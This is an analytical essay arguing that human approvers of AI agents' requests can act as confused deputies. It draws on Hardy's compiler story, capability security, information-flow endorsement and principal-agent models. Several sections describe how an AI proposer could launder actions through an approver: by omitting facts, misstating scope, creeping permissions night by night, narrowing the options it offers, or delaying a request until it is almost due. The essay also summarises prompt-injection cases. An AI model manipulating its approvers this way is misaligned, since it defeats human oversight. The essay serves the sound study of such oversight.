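# Human approvers as confused deputies for AI proposers

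## Approval gates and Hardy's confused deputy

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where an action waits until someone with the right to release it approves or rejects it. Banks that require a second signature on large payments have long used gates. Companies now also use them for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or move money. An operator who does not trust an agent to take some step alone can withhold permission for that step and have the agent ask a person instead.

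An approval gate gives the person the formal right to decide. But the agent chooses which action to ask for and when to ask, and it usually writes the explanation that the person reads before answering. It is therefore less clear who has effective control over the outcome, which economists call real authority. A very similar problem has been known in computer security since the 1980s as the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something leads a party that has it into using it on their behalf.

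A gate has five parts. The *proposer* is the AI system that requests an action it has no permission to carry out. Permission here means what a party may do directly. The *request text* is what the approver reads, including the action, the reasons for it, and perhaps an excerpt from a log. The *approver* is the person who must approve the action before it can go ahead, although some designs use a second model instead. The *executor* is the software that carries out the action, typically after checking only that a valid approval exists. The *record* is the entry kept afterwards, which normally includes the approver's name.

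### Where gates stand today

Most people encounter these gates in programming. A coding agent proposes a command or a change to a file, and the developer allows or refuses it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed roughly 400,000 interactive sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Many teams have a later gate at the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared codebase.

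Agents that handle money do not always have approval gates, because each developer decides whether to add one. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit of the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can reach, but by default none of them checks an individual call, including its amount and recipient, against a policy before the call takes effect. Stripe's own servers may add checks that the public code does not show. A LangChain developer can add a step that waits for a human, while in LlamaIndex such a pause exists only if the tool's developer builds one.

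In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a much stricter approval gate. AI systems would ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a transaction above a certain value or the firing of an employee. The human would have to understand the rationale, costs and benefits rather than just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach the necessary background first and even set a quiz. Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop such a rule because it slows everything down. The rule also affects who decides, because the AI seeking approval would be teaching the person who grants it.

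The most consequential approval gates may be those inside AI laboratories, because the code that passes through them helps build the next generation of models. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" its work instead of writing code line by line. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

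That last figure is per engineer, so if human colleagues still read every change before approving it, each of them would have about 45 times as much to read as two years earlier. Either people now read much less of each change, or models do part of the reviewing. The prospectus lists code review among Claude's tasks, but it does not state how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. By June, human code review had become the constraint on the company's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

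An invented case shows the five parts at work. An operations agent watches a company's servers. It has read-only access, so it can view logs, schedules and settings but cannot change anything. One night the billing job fails. The agent traces the failure to a refused write and sends a three-sentence request to the engineer on call. The request explains that the job runs under a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) and that this account cannot write to the finance archive. It then asks the engineer to grant the account write access so that billing can run. The engineer has authority to grant access to that archive and to many other things. The engineer reads the request and approves it, the permission system makes the change, and the log records that the engineer gave a service account write access to the finance archive.

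The grant may be a bad idea even if everything in that request is true. The archive might hold ten years of closed invoices when the job only needs to write to one folder. Or the job's settings might point at the wrong place, in which case the system worked properly when it refused the write. The agent could not have made the change itself, yet it got the change made in terms it chose. It therefore helps to distinguish permission from *authority*, which here means everything a party can bring about, directly or through the predictable behaviour of others. An agent whose requests are always approved has authority over a good deal, even though it has no permission to change anything itself.

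### The compiler and the billing file

The original confused deputy damaged a billing system. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier, when he was at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

One of the programs was a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, stored in a system directory called SYSX. Customers started it with the command RUN (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers later extended the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed permission to write there, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own home directory.

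SYSX also contained the billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with the debugging output.

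No component was clearly at fault. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file and never wrote to it directly. The compiler had permission for every write it performed. The operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy even defends the code that did the damage, saying it was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice this in time, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it would not have been clear what to do.

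He goes through the obvious repairs, and each of them breaks something or misses something:

- The compiler could refuse any output file in another directory. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so this takes away a useful feature.
- It could refuse names that begin with SYSX. But the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and a person with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there.
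- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name. That leaves every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and someone has to modify the compiler whenever a new one appears.

Putting more intelligence into the operating system didn't help either. The rules on when a program may open a file kept growing. Every new permission opened a hole in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions always broke programs that had worked. When Hardy last wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

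Tymshare built one fix aimed at the underlying problem. A new system call let the compiler "switch hats" by specifying, before it opened a file, whether it was using its own licence or the customer's permissions. When it used the customer's permissions, a request to open (SYSX)BILL failed, as it should. But some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two hats, the system had other kinds of authority besides file access, and the modifications spread through the system instead of staying in one place.

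Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer's permissions, which came with the RUN command, and the licence from Tymshare. The statistics belonged under the licence and the debugging output under the customer's permissions. Before the hats were introduced, however, the compiler could not mark which authority a request should use, and the operating system granted the request if either source covered it. Hardy sees a further sign of bad design in the compiler receiving the name of a file and the right to write to it by separate routes. In the request that caused the damage, the name came from the customer and the right came from Tymshare.

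### Joining designation to authority

Hardy recommends combining an object's name with the right to use it. A capability token (security engineers say "capability", which can be confused with an AI system's abilities) is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and authorizes its use. To designate an object is to identify it as the one a request concerns. A file name only designates a file, so anyone who learns the name can use it in a request.

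In a system that uses tokens, the engineers give the compiler a token for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a token for the output file instead of its name. The compiler uses its own token to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no token for it, and can't make the compiler write to it by giving its name. The compiler therefore doesn't need to check file names against a list of sensitive files. Unix programs do something similar when one process passes another an open file.

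Hardy had feared that a system built this way would fill its storage with tokens. But in KeyKOS, the operating system he worked on afterwards, tokens replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the result was usually smaller than a comparable conventional system. He was less impressed by systems that added tokens to the traditional mechanisms, which he thought sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by programmers in the same tradition, passes on his summary of the approach, "don't separate designation from authority", and remarks that the phrase mainly helps people who already understand it. The compiler example shows what the phrase means in practice.

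*Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses the term *ambient authority* for what the compiler had, which is authority that its holder exercises without selecting it. The report compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Ordinary Unix file permissions work like that. A program that asks to open a file presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account under which the program runs. With keys, a program can attach a purpose to each one, such as one key for billing and another for the output the customer asked for. The compiler had no such keys, and it used access that it was supposed to have for the wrong purpose.

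Keys are not quite enough on their own, though, because a program that tries every key until one works loses the benefit of having separate keys. Miller and colleagues therefore rate a system without ambient authority as better, and a system in which designating an object always conveys the right to use it as best, because each request must then carry its own authority. They also say that no such design guarantees that a deputy will never be confused.

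The engineer in the running example has ambient authority in very nearly this sense. The engineer is logged in with an administrator's account, and a click on "Approve" draws on whatever rights that account has. The click does not indicate which of those rights the request needed or why the company gave them to the engineer.

The related principle of *least authority* (least privilege in the older literature) is that each party should get only the authority its present task needs. Miller and colleagues point out that a grant should cover as few resources as possible and go to as narrow a recipient as possible, such as one running copy of a program rather than everything that runs under a user's account. Tymshare's licence covered too many resources, since it applied to the whole directory when the compiler needed to write to only one file.

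A narrower licence would have saved the billing records but not removed the confusion. If the engineers had let the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and nowhere else in SYSX, a customer could still have named that file for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Hardy hints at this when he reminds anyone who wants to solve the problem without tokens that the statistics file needs protection too. Least authority therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can do, while joining designation to authority removes this particular way of confusing it. For the engineer, least authority would mean granting access to one folder for one job, perhaps for one night. That is clearly better than opening the whole archive, but the agent would still name the folder.

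### Who the deputy is

Most current writing on AI agents that borrows Hardy's term casts the AI as the deputy. In a prompt injection attack, an agent with its user's access rights reads an email or web page and follows instructions that somebody has planted in the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The post calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy because a program can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no internal boundary to enforce. David C therefore recommends limits outside the model, including a rule that a model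 reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

The action alone does not show whether an agent has gone wrong in this way. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) judge the action by its context. An agent that deletes a file may be doing its job or committing a breach, depending on whose instruction it followed and whether the deletion serves the user's task. Other papers apply Hardy's term to more complicated arrangements. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends it to chains in which one agent acts for another that acts for a person, and proposes limiting the last agent to the rights that every link in the chain has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) covers agents that end up using authority derived from a user on someone else's behalf. In Mellafe Zuvic's payments version,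 a compromised model requests that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. The account number has the right format and the agent is allowed to use the tool, and in the test LangChain's default code made the change.

An approval gate makes the human the deputy. The operations agent cannot give anyone access to the finance archive, but the engineer can, using rights granted by the employer. The agent supplies the designation (this account, that archive, write access) and the engineer supplies the authority, just as the user at Tymshare named the file and the compiler had the licence to write to it.

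| | Hardy's compiler | Prompt injection | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The AI agent | The engineer |
| Deputy's own authority | Licence to write in SYSX | The user's access rights | Right to grant access |
| Party without that authority | The customer | Whoever wrote the planted text | The operations agent |
| What this party supplies | A file name | Instructions inside a document | A written request |
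| Possible harm | Loss of the billing file | Payout to an attacker | A finance archive open to the wrong writes |

The last two columns can also describe a single incident. Approval gates are a common remedy for the weakness in the middle column, and *Keeping Humans in the Loop* recommends them partly as protection against phishing when an assistant is about to spend money or hand over credentials. But if the planted text has already misled the agent, the misled agent writes the explanation that the approver reads. The approver's version of the problem can also arise without an attacker. An agent that has misread a log, or that is more single-minded about repairing the billing job than its operator would like, can send the engineer the same three sentences.

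## Whether a human approver can be a confused deputy

The case for treating the engineer as a confused deputy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The proposer has no permission to carry out the action.
2. The approver has that permission.
3. The action happens if and only if the approver says yes.
4. The approver's answer depends on material that the proposer controls.
5. The proposer's authority therefore includes every action it can get approved.

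Premises 1 to 3 describe how the gate is built, and an operator can check them in the configuration. In premise 3, the "only if" gives the approver a veto, and the "if" means that the executor carries out every approved action without further checks. Some payment systems reject transfers to unknown accounts even after a manager has approved them. In those systems the "if" is false, and the proposer has less authority.

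Premise 4 is about how approvers behave, and it holds more strongly for some than for others. An engineer who opens the job's settings before answering depends less on the agent's three sentences than one who just reads those sentences on a phone at three in the morning. Even the careful engineer depends on the agent somewhat, because they would not have touched the finance archive that night without a request.

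The conclusion can be put in symbols. Let $P$ be the set of actions the proposer may perform directly and $M$ the set of messages it can send. Let $Y(a,m)=1$ mean that the approver, given everything else they know, says yes to action $a$ when message $m$ comes with it. Then

$$\text{authority of the proposer} = P \cup \{a : Y(a,m)=1 \text{ for some } m \in M\}.$$

A careful human approver limits the additional actions an AI can get carried out through approval. If the approver agrees to everything, the AI can get any action carried out that the approver has the power to approve.

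### Permission and authority

Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, gives a reason in *Robust Composition* (2006) for counting what the engineer does as part of the agent's authority. He uses the example of a Unix password file that Alice may write to and Bob may not. If Bob is allowed to talk to Alice, and Alice chooses to write whatever text he asks for, then Bob has authority to write the file, with Alice acting as his proxy. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions and partly from Alice's behaviour, so it cannot be determined from a list of permissions alone. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both concepts for a small programming language.

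The distinction matters for deciding whether an arrangement is safe. Suppose Bob must never be able to change a certain file. Miller calls it unsafe to check only the permissions Bob has now, or only those he might acquire later, because either check can approve an arrangement in which Bob gets Alice to make the change. A safe method has to bound Bob's authority. The easiest way is to assume that everyone Bob can reach might do anything their permissions allow, but this rejects many arrangements that would have been fine. A tighter bound also considers how some of the intermediaries behave. In Miller's notation, $EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA$, where $EA$ is the authority Bob will eventually have, $BA$ is the bound that uses behaviour, and $TA$ is the bound that uses only the layout of permissions.

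The operations agent passes any check of permissions. It has read-only access both before and after the approval, since the new right belongs to the service account. The loosest safe bound on what the agent can cause would include everything the engineer can grant, which is a reason not to let the agent send requests. A useful bound depends on which requests the engineer would refuse. An analyst can often learn this from the code when the approver is a program, but for a human approver the analyst has only a record of past answers, which supports an estimate and not the guarantee that Miller's method needs.

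Authority can also grow without anyone changing a setting. In *Permity* (August 2026), Nicol asked a mailing list on token-based security whether "permission" and "authority" needed clearer names. Alan Karp replied that a party's authority changes when the thing it invokes starts to behave differently, even if the party's permission stays the same. He gave the example of a web page that only the server and its administrator have permission to read, but that anyone can see because the server shows it to whoever asks. By the same reasoning, an engineer who used to read an agent's requests closely and now skims them has enlarged the agent's authority.

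Calling the agent "read-only" is accurate only at the level of the file system, which does not let the agent write. If an auditor treats the agent and an engineer who always agrees to its proposals as a single component, that component can write. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* makes the general point that permission is relative to a frame of reference, while authority is not.

Some people on the list disliked the vocabulary. Matt Rice objected that "authority" suggests somebody authorized the action, and preferred "ability" for power that leaks through a deputy. Miller kept "authority" and described the confused deputy as one of many cases in which a party's actual authority exceeds what was intended. His description also limits what the five-step argument proves. Operators install gates so that agents can get some things done by asking, so a proposer normally has more authority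 than permission. It becomes a problem when the extra authority exceeds what the operator meant to allow.

### A formal definition, and the limit of capability tokens

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. They model a system as a series of commands, each of which runs with the rights of some party. One place in the series is blank, and an adversary with lower rights may insert any commands there. The definition concerns the memory locations that the adversary would like to change. For each of them, and for anything the adversary inserts, at least one of two conditions must hold:

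- The location ends up with the same value whatever the adversary inserts.
- The adversary could have put that value there using only its own rights.

Let $I$ be the set of locations the adversary cares about. Let $H_c(r)$ be the final value of location $r$ when the adversary inserts commands $c$, and $D_d(r)$ its final value when the adversary runs commands $d$ alone with its own rights. Considering only runs that finish, the program is free of confused deputy attacks if

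$$\forall c\ \ \forall r \in I:\quad \big(\forall c'\ \ H_{c'}(r)=H_c(r)\big)\ \lor\ \big(\exists d\ \ D_d(r)=H_c(r)\big).$$

In the first case the adversary has no influence. In the second it has no need of a deputy.

The billing request fails both conditions. The location is the archive's list of accounts with write access, which gains an entry if the agent sends its request and doesn't change if it sends nothing. The agent could not have added the entry itself. By this definition, the gate contains a confused deputy attack, and so does every gate where a request can lead to an action the proposer could not have carried out alone, even if the approval was well judged.

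Rajani and colleagues met the same problem in their version of the compiler story, in which the compiler charges customers according to the source file they submit. A customer can therefore legitimately change the billing record by submitting a longer file. To allow this, they let a designer mark a command as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy acts for the other party on purpose, and they apply the test only to stretches of the program without endorsed commands. But if a designer marks the engineer's approval as endorsed, the gate passes the test however carelessly the engineer reads. So either all useful gates fail the test or all of them pass, depending on whether approvals are marked as endorsed. The definition identifies the deputy correctly but does not specify what makes an endorsement good.

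The same work also shows the limits of Hardy's remedy, capability tokens. Tokens stop attacks by *explicit designation*, in which the adversary tells the deputy where to write, as Tymshare's customer did. They do not stop attacks by *implicit designation*, in which the adversary influences how the deputy uses a right it already holds. Three of the examples have close counterparts at an approval gate. The table also covers two alternatives to tokens, both of which label data by who has influenced it.

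| What the adversary controls | Counterpart at a gate | Capability tokens | Tracking of copied data | Tracking of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | The agent names the archive | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The value written to a fixed location | The agent drafts code that the engineer merges | Do not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A true-or-false value that selects one of two fixed results | The agent's reasons tip the answer to yes | Do not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it |

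Persuasion belongs in the bottom row, where the example is a deputy's program that writes 41 to a protected location if a certain value is true and 42 if it is false. The adversary can set that value, so it decides what the location contains without naming the location or supplying the number. An approver whose answer depends on the agent's explanation is in the same position, with "release" and "do not release" in place of 41 and 42. Replacing the file name with a token would not prevent this, because the engineer's right to open the archive never came from the agent.

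Rajani and colleagues prove that tokens prevent every attack if no deputy outside the endorsed parts of the program starts with, or finds in memory, a token for something the adversary wants but cannot write. They call this restriction extremely strong. At a gate, it would require an approver who holds no right that the proposer lacks, so the proposer would have no reason to ask for approval.

Tracking all influence works without that condition, but it also rejects some harmless programs. The system labels each value with the parties that affected it, including those that only affected which branch the program took, and prevents low-trust influence from reaching a protected location. At a gate, it would block every action whose approval was influenced at all by the request, unless the designer had marked the approval as endorsed.

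### Approval as endorsement

Endorsement is a term from information-flow security, which studies how data from one party can affect data that another party relies on. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it. An engineer who approves an agent's request endorses it in this sense, because the permission system then treats text from an agent that may not change anything as an instruction from the engineer.

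Endorsement is easiest to defend when a check comes first. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that must hold back new data until an embargo ends, but takes the current time from the person making the request. That person can get the data early by giving a false time. The paper presents a different policy as acceptable, under which a requester may name any time in the past. The program confirms that the time is past and then endorses it. This works because the check settles the only thing the policy requires. The engineer can confirm that the service account exists and that the write failed, but what matters is whether billing should write to the archive at all, and that is harder to confirm.

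Information-flow theory also limits what an untrusted party may influence. *Robust declassification* is a condition on programs that deliberately release secrets. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic say that an attacker should not be able to affect what information the program releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes should learn no more than one who only watches. In their example, a program publishes the secret $z$ if the condition $x$ is true. An attacker who can change $x$ controls whether a release happens, and one who can copy another secret into $z$ controls what is released.

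The condition applies literally when an agent asks to send a confidential file outside the company, and by analogy to other approvals, where the gate releases the approver's authority instead of a secret. Myers and colleagues point out that access control only stops an attacker from releasing information directly, while robustness also stops the attacker from influencing the release. An approval gate alone is only access control in this sense, because it prevents the agent from acting on its own but doesn't limit the agent's influence over the engineer.

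No working approval gate could meet the full robustness condition, because the agent decides what to ask for. Myers and colleagues concede that robustness is too strict for many real systems, and they relax it by adding endorsement, which allows untrusted data limited influence. For approvals, this brings back the original problem of deciding which endorsements are justified.

A second condition, *transparent endorsement*, partly answers the question. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Alice's bid is sent in a form that Bob cannot read but can use to construct his own. Bob bids one more than Alice and wins at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer wrongly endorses this bid as Bob's own choice, when it may depend on a secret he was not supposed to use. A password checker can fail in the same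 way if faulty code passes it the stored password as the visitor's guess.

At an approval gate, this condition would rule out requests shaped by information meant to keep the proposer in check. Suppose a company picks payments for close audit by a rule that its agents must not see, and another component that knows the rule fills in the amounts on an agent's requests. The approver should not endorse such a request, even if every statement in it is true. But "transparent" here only restricts what the provider may draw on, and does not require that the approver understand anything. An agent can meet the condition with an invented reason, as long as it uses only information it was allowed to read.

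Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, express these conditions in a common form. They compare the real adversary with an imaginary one that lacks some power. A program is secure if, for everything the real adversary does, some weaker adversary could have produced the same behaviour:

$$\forall A_{\text{real}}\ \ \exists A_{\text{ideal}}:\quad [\![\,p \mid A_{\text{real}}\,]\!] \approx [\![\,p \mid A_{\text{ideal}}\,]\!].$$

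Here $p$ is the program and $\approx$ means that the two cases match in what the system does and in what the adversary learns. For robust declassification, the weaker adversary cannot corrupt data. For *nonmalleable information flow*, which combines the controls on releasing secrets and on endorsing data, it cannot alter data according to secrets it cannot see. A computer-checked proof also shows that any program accepted by the paper's type checker gives a real adversary no more power than one who can interact with the program only where it releases secrets or endorses data. This supports the common practice of auditing those points closely. A gate built to that standard would confine the agent's influence to the approval itself, but would not ensure that the approver decided correctly.

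One possible test of an approval is to compare the real proposer with a hypothetical weaker one that can ask for the action but can't influence what the approver knows about it. If a properly informed approver would also have approved the weaker proposer's request, the real proposer gained nothing by choosing the wording.

### What is being approved, and whether it should be

The two variables in Myers and colleagues' program correspond to two mistakes an approver can make. The approver can misunderstand what the action is, as when the engineer believes the request covers one folder but it covers the archive. The approver can also understand the action but misjudge whether to allow it, as when the engineer knows exactly which account will get which access but wrongly believes that billing needs it.

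The two mistakes need different remedies. Showing the exact account, folder and duration in wording the agent cannot edit prevents much of the first. It does little to prevent the second, because an engineer can read an exact description of a bad idea and still agree to it. One mistake can also lead to the other, as when an engineer is convinced by a story about a broken billing job and sees no need to read the list of folders.

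Clickjacking is an attack on the first point alone. A hostile web page tricks the user into clicking a button with real consequences, such as one that starts a webcam recording, when they mean to click on something harmless, such as a game. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* identifies the browser as the deputy and ambient authority as the cause. The browser attaches the user's login credentials to every request for a site and cannot mark whether the user or a visited page directed the request. The paper proposes putting an unguessable secret in the address of any page with a sensitive button, so that a hostile page cannot load it. This is Hardy's remedy again, and it works here because the user never considered the action. It would not help someone who sees the correct button, understands it, and has been talked into pressing it.

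Phishing usually aims to obtain a credential, such as a password. An attacker who has the password can act without asking anyone, so premise 1 no longer holds. Some phishing instead gets the victim to make a payment, and then all the premises hold. That case differs from the operations agent's because the phisher uses a false identity. The operations agent is who it claims to be, so checking who sent the request doesn't reveal whether the request is sound.

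A Trojan horse is a program that openly does something useful while secretly doing something else with the rights of whoever runs it. The operations agent never runs with the engineer's rights. However, both problems can occur in a pull request. If an agent submits code with a harmful function and the reviewer approves it without noticing, the code then behaves as a Trojan horse.

Good advice has the same structure as the harmful cases. A junior colleague without access explains to an engineer why a folder should be opened, and the engineer agrees and opens it. All four premises and the conclusion hold, yet nobody would call the engineer confused. The premises are enough to identify where a confused deputy could arise, but another condition is needed to distinguish a misled approver from a well-advised one.

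### Three objections

An engineer, unlike a compiler, can understand a request and refuse it. This is the most important difference between the two, and it reduces the proposer's authority. If the engineer refused every harmful request and no others, the conclusion in step 5 would still be true but would be no cause for concern. To protect the archive, though, the engineer has to refuse the right requests, and in the running example the information needed to identify them comes largely from the agent. An engineer who understands requests can also be persuaded to approve a harmful one, which a compiler can't be. How often approvers refuse when they should is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

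A more technical objection is that the engineer acts on only one authority, because the right to open the archive comes entirely from the employer. Hardy traced the compiler's error to its two sources of authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same explanation to AI agents, which hold their operator's credentials while acting for users.

The literature supports both readings. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authorities from multiple sources, which favours the objection. But they define a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately, and that can happen to an engineer whose authority has a single source. The formal definition of Rajani and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of authorities either. So the engineer is a confused deputy in the wider sense and usually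 not in Hardy's narrower one. The distinction matters in practice because switching hats or handing over tokens helps a deputy that has mixed up two authorities, which the engineer has not done.

It is also fair to object that being misinformed is not the same as being confused. The compiler had no false beliefs when it wrote to a real file under its real name. An engineer who reads a false summary has been deceived, and people would ordinarily blame whoever wrote it. But "confused" in the technical sense does not describe a state of mind. Rajani and colleagues say informally that a confused deputy thinks it is acting on its own authority, but their definition depends only on what ends up in memory and who could have put it there. The objection is right about remedies, since better information would not have helped the compiler but may help the engineer a great deal. It is less convincing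 as a reason to set the comparison aside, because an approver can release the wrong action without believing anything false if the agent told the truth but left something out.

### When an approval launders an action

The missing criterion has to distinguish good advice from other advice without blaming the proposer for every influence it has. Cecchetti and colleagues use "laundering" to describe how an adversary extracts confidential data through a release that the program provides for another purpose. For approvals, laundering can mean that an action outside the proposer's permission takes effect under the name of an approver who would have refused it if adequately informed. Under this definition, a proposer can launder an action without lying or intending to mislead.

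A false approval is a yes to a request that should have been refused. It can happen without laundering, as when a reckless engineer knows everything about a dangerous change and approves it anyway. Laundering can also happen without a false approval. If an overcautious engineer approves a harmless change only because the agent left out some irrelevant detail, the approval launders the action even though there was no good reason to refuse it.

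As a starting definition, an approver is "adequately informed" if they know what the action will do and the facts they would consider relevant. The six cases below show where this definition needs to be more precise.

Suppose an agent asks an engineer for write access to one folder, for one job, until morning. Everything in the request is true. The engineer approves it, and would still approve it after an hour reading the logs. The agent has brought about something it had no permission to do, but this is not laundering, because the engineer's approval would survive that review. Without the endorsement condition, the formal definition would have counted this case as laundering.

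An agent's evidence can be true but selective. The agent correctly reports that billing failed because a write was refused, but leaves out that somebody changed the job's settings that afternoon, after which the job began writing to the archive. An engineer who knew this would have corrected the settings and refused the request, so the approval makes an improper action look legitimate. Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions would not have changed the engineer's answer. It is hard to prove that one did, because the log records only that the engineer approved the request, not what the engineer would have decided with the missing information.

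An agent's summary may be false, as when it mentions one folder but the attached command opens the whole archive. If the engineer would have refused the wider grant, this is laundering, because the engineer was mistaken about what the command does. Not every false statement launders an approval, though. If the agent writes that a job failed three times when it failed twice, and the engineer would have agreed either way, the approval still reflects the engineer's informed judgment, even though the operator has good reason to want the error fixed.

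**An accurate request with an unseen consequence.** The agent asks for access to one folder and describes it correctly. Neither the agent nor the engineer knows that another program emails everything in that folder to customers each night. Nobody misled the engineer, much as nobody misled Hardy's compiler. Whether this counts as laundering depends on how much an approver must know to be adequately informed. If the approver must know every consequence, every unlucky approval becomes laundering. A workable limit is to require only what the proposer knew or an ordinary check would have shown. Under that limit, the approval counts as laundering if the folder's documentation mentions the nightly emails, and as an accident if nobody could have found out about them in time.

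Suppose the agent asks each night for write access to one more folder, and each request is reasonable on its own. After two months the service account can write to most of the archive, which the engineer would never have granted in one step. Adequate information must therefore include what the approver has already granted. An engineer who saw that history would probably have refused at some point, but there may be no particular night on which one more folder was too many. In that case the whole series has to count as the action, and applying the definition requires somebody to decide which requests belong together.

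An agent trying to get invoices out offers an engineer three options: cancel the billing run, open the archive to every account, or give the service account write access. The engineer sensibly picks the last, the only acceptable one. If the agent could also have suggested correcting one line in the settings, and the engineer would have chosen that, then the engineer lacked a relevant fact and the approval only makes the action look properly authorized. Adequate information therefore has to include the alternatives. If there were only three options, the engineer made an informed choice in a bad situation.

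The menu case also shows a gap in the definition. Suppose the agent noticed the wrong setting at noon but asked for nothing until twenty minutes before the invoices were due, when it was too late to correct the setting. A fully informed engineer might still grant the access as the least bad choice, and by the definition nothing would have been laundered. Yet the agent obtained the access by waiting, which it needed no permission to do. A test applied only at the moment of approval will miss this, so an operator who cares about it also has to look at what the proposer did before asking.

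## How much a proposer can obtain from a fully rational approver

An engineer does not make a mistake by opening the archive twenty minutes before the invoices are due when no better choice is left. Economists and political scientists have studied situations like this since the 1970s. Their models assume an approver who reads everything, reasons correctly and knows what the proposer wants, and can be used to calculate how much the proposer still gets. Real approvers also overlook things, so a real proposer may get more.

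### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained that the right to decide (formal authority) and effective control over the decision (real authority) can end up with different people because one party knows more. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has no good reason to do so if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

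In their model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither would pick at random. In the terms of an approval gate, the approver learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the proposer does so with probability $e$. An informed approver picks the best project, which is worth $B$. An uninformed approver can accept the proposer's recommendation or do nothing. The recommended project is worth $\alpha B$ to the approver on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two parties' interests match. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the uninformed approver says yes. If investigating costs $g(E)$, the approver's expected payoff is

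$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The approver does best by investigating until the added burden of a little more effort equals its added benefit, $g'(E) = (1-\alpha e)B$. The right-hand side falls as $e$ rises, so the more often the proposer understands the situation, the less the approver gains from investigating independently.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, let $B=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $g(E)=E^2/2$, so that the best choice of $E$ is $1-0.8e$. If an AI agent understands the situation half the time, the approver should investigate enough to be informed 60% of the time, and the agent's recommendation settles 20% of cases. If the agent understands the situation 95% of the time, the approver should be informed only 24% of the time, and the agent's recommendation settles 72% of cases. The approver's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.79. An approver can therefore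 benefit from handing over real authority, and its formal rights do not change when it does so.

A heavy workload and a short deadline have similar effects. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more subordinates investigates each of them less, and one with little time makes only a cursory check. They also suggest informally that a subordinate whose project does not suit the superior might hold it back until little time is left. A superior who understood this would look harder at late proposals, which is a reasonable response to the agent that held back its request until the invoices were almost due.

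In the model, lax supervision by a somewhat overloaded supervisor can also benefit the firm, because subordinates put more work into finding good projects if they expect to get their way. This argument applies only if subordinates need motivating, and an AI agent that reads the logs whenever somebody runs it probably does not.

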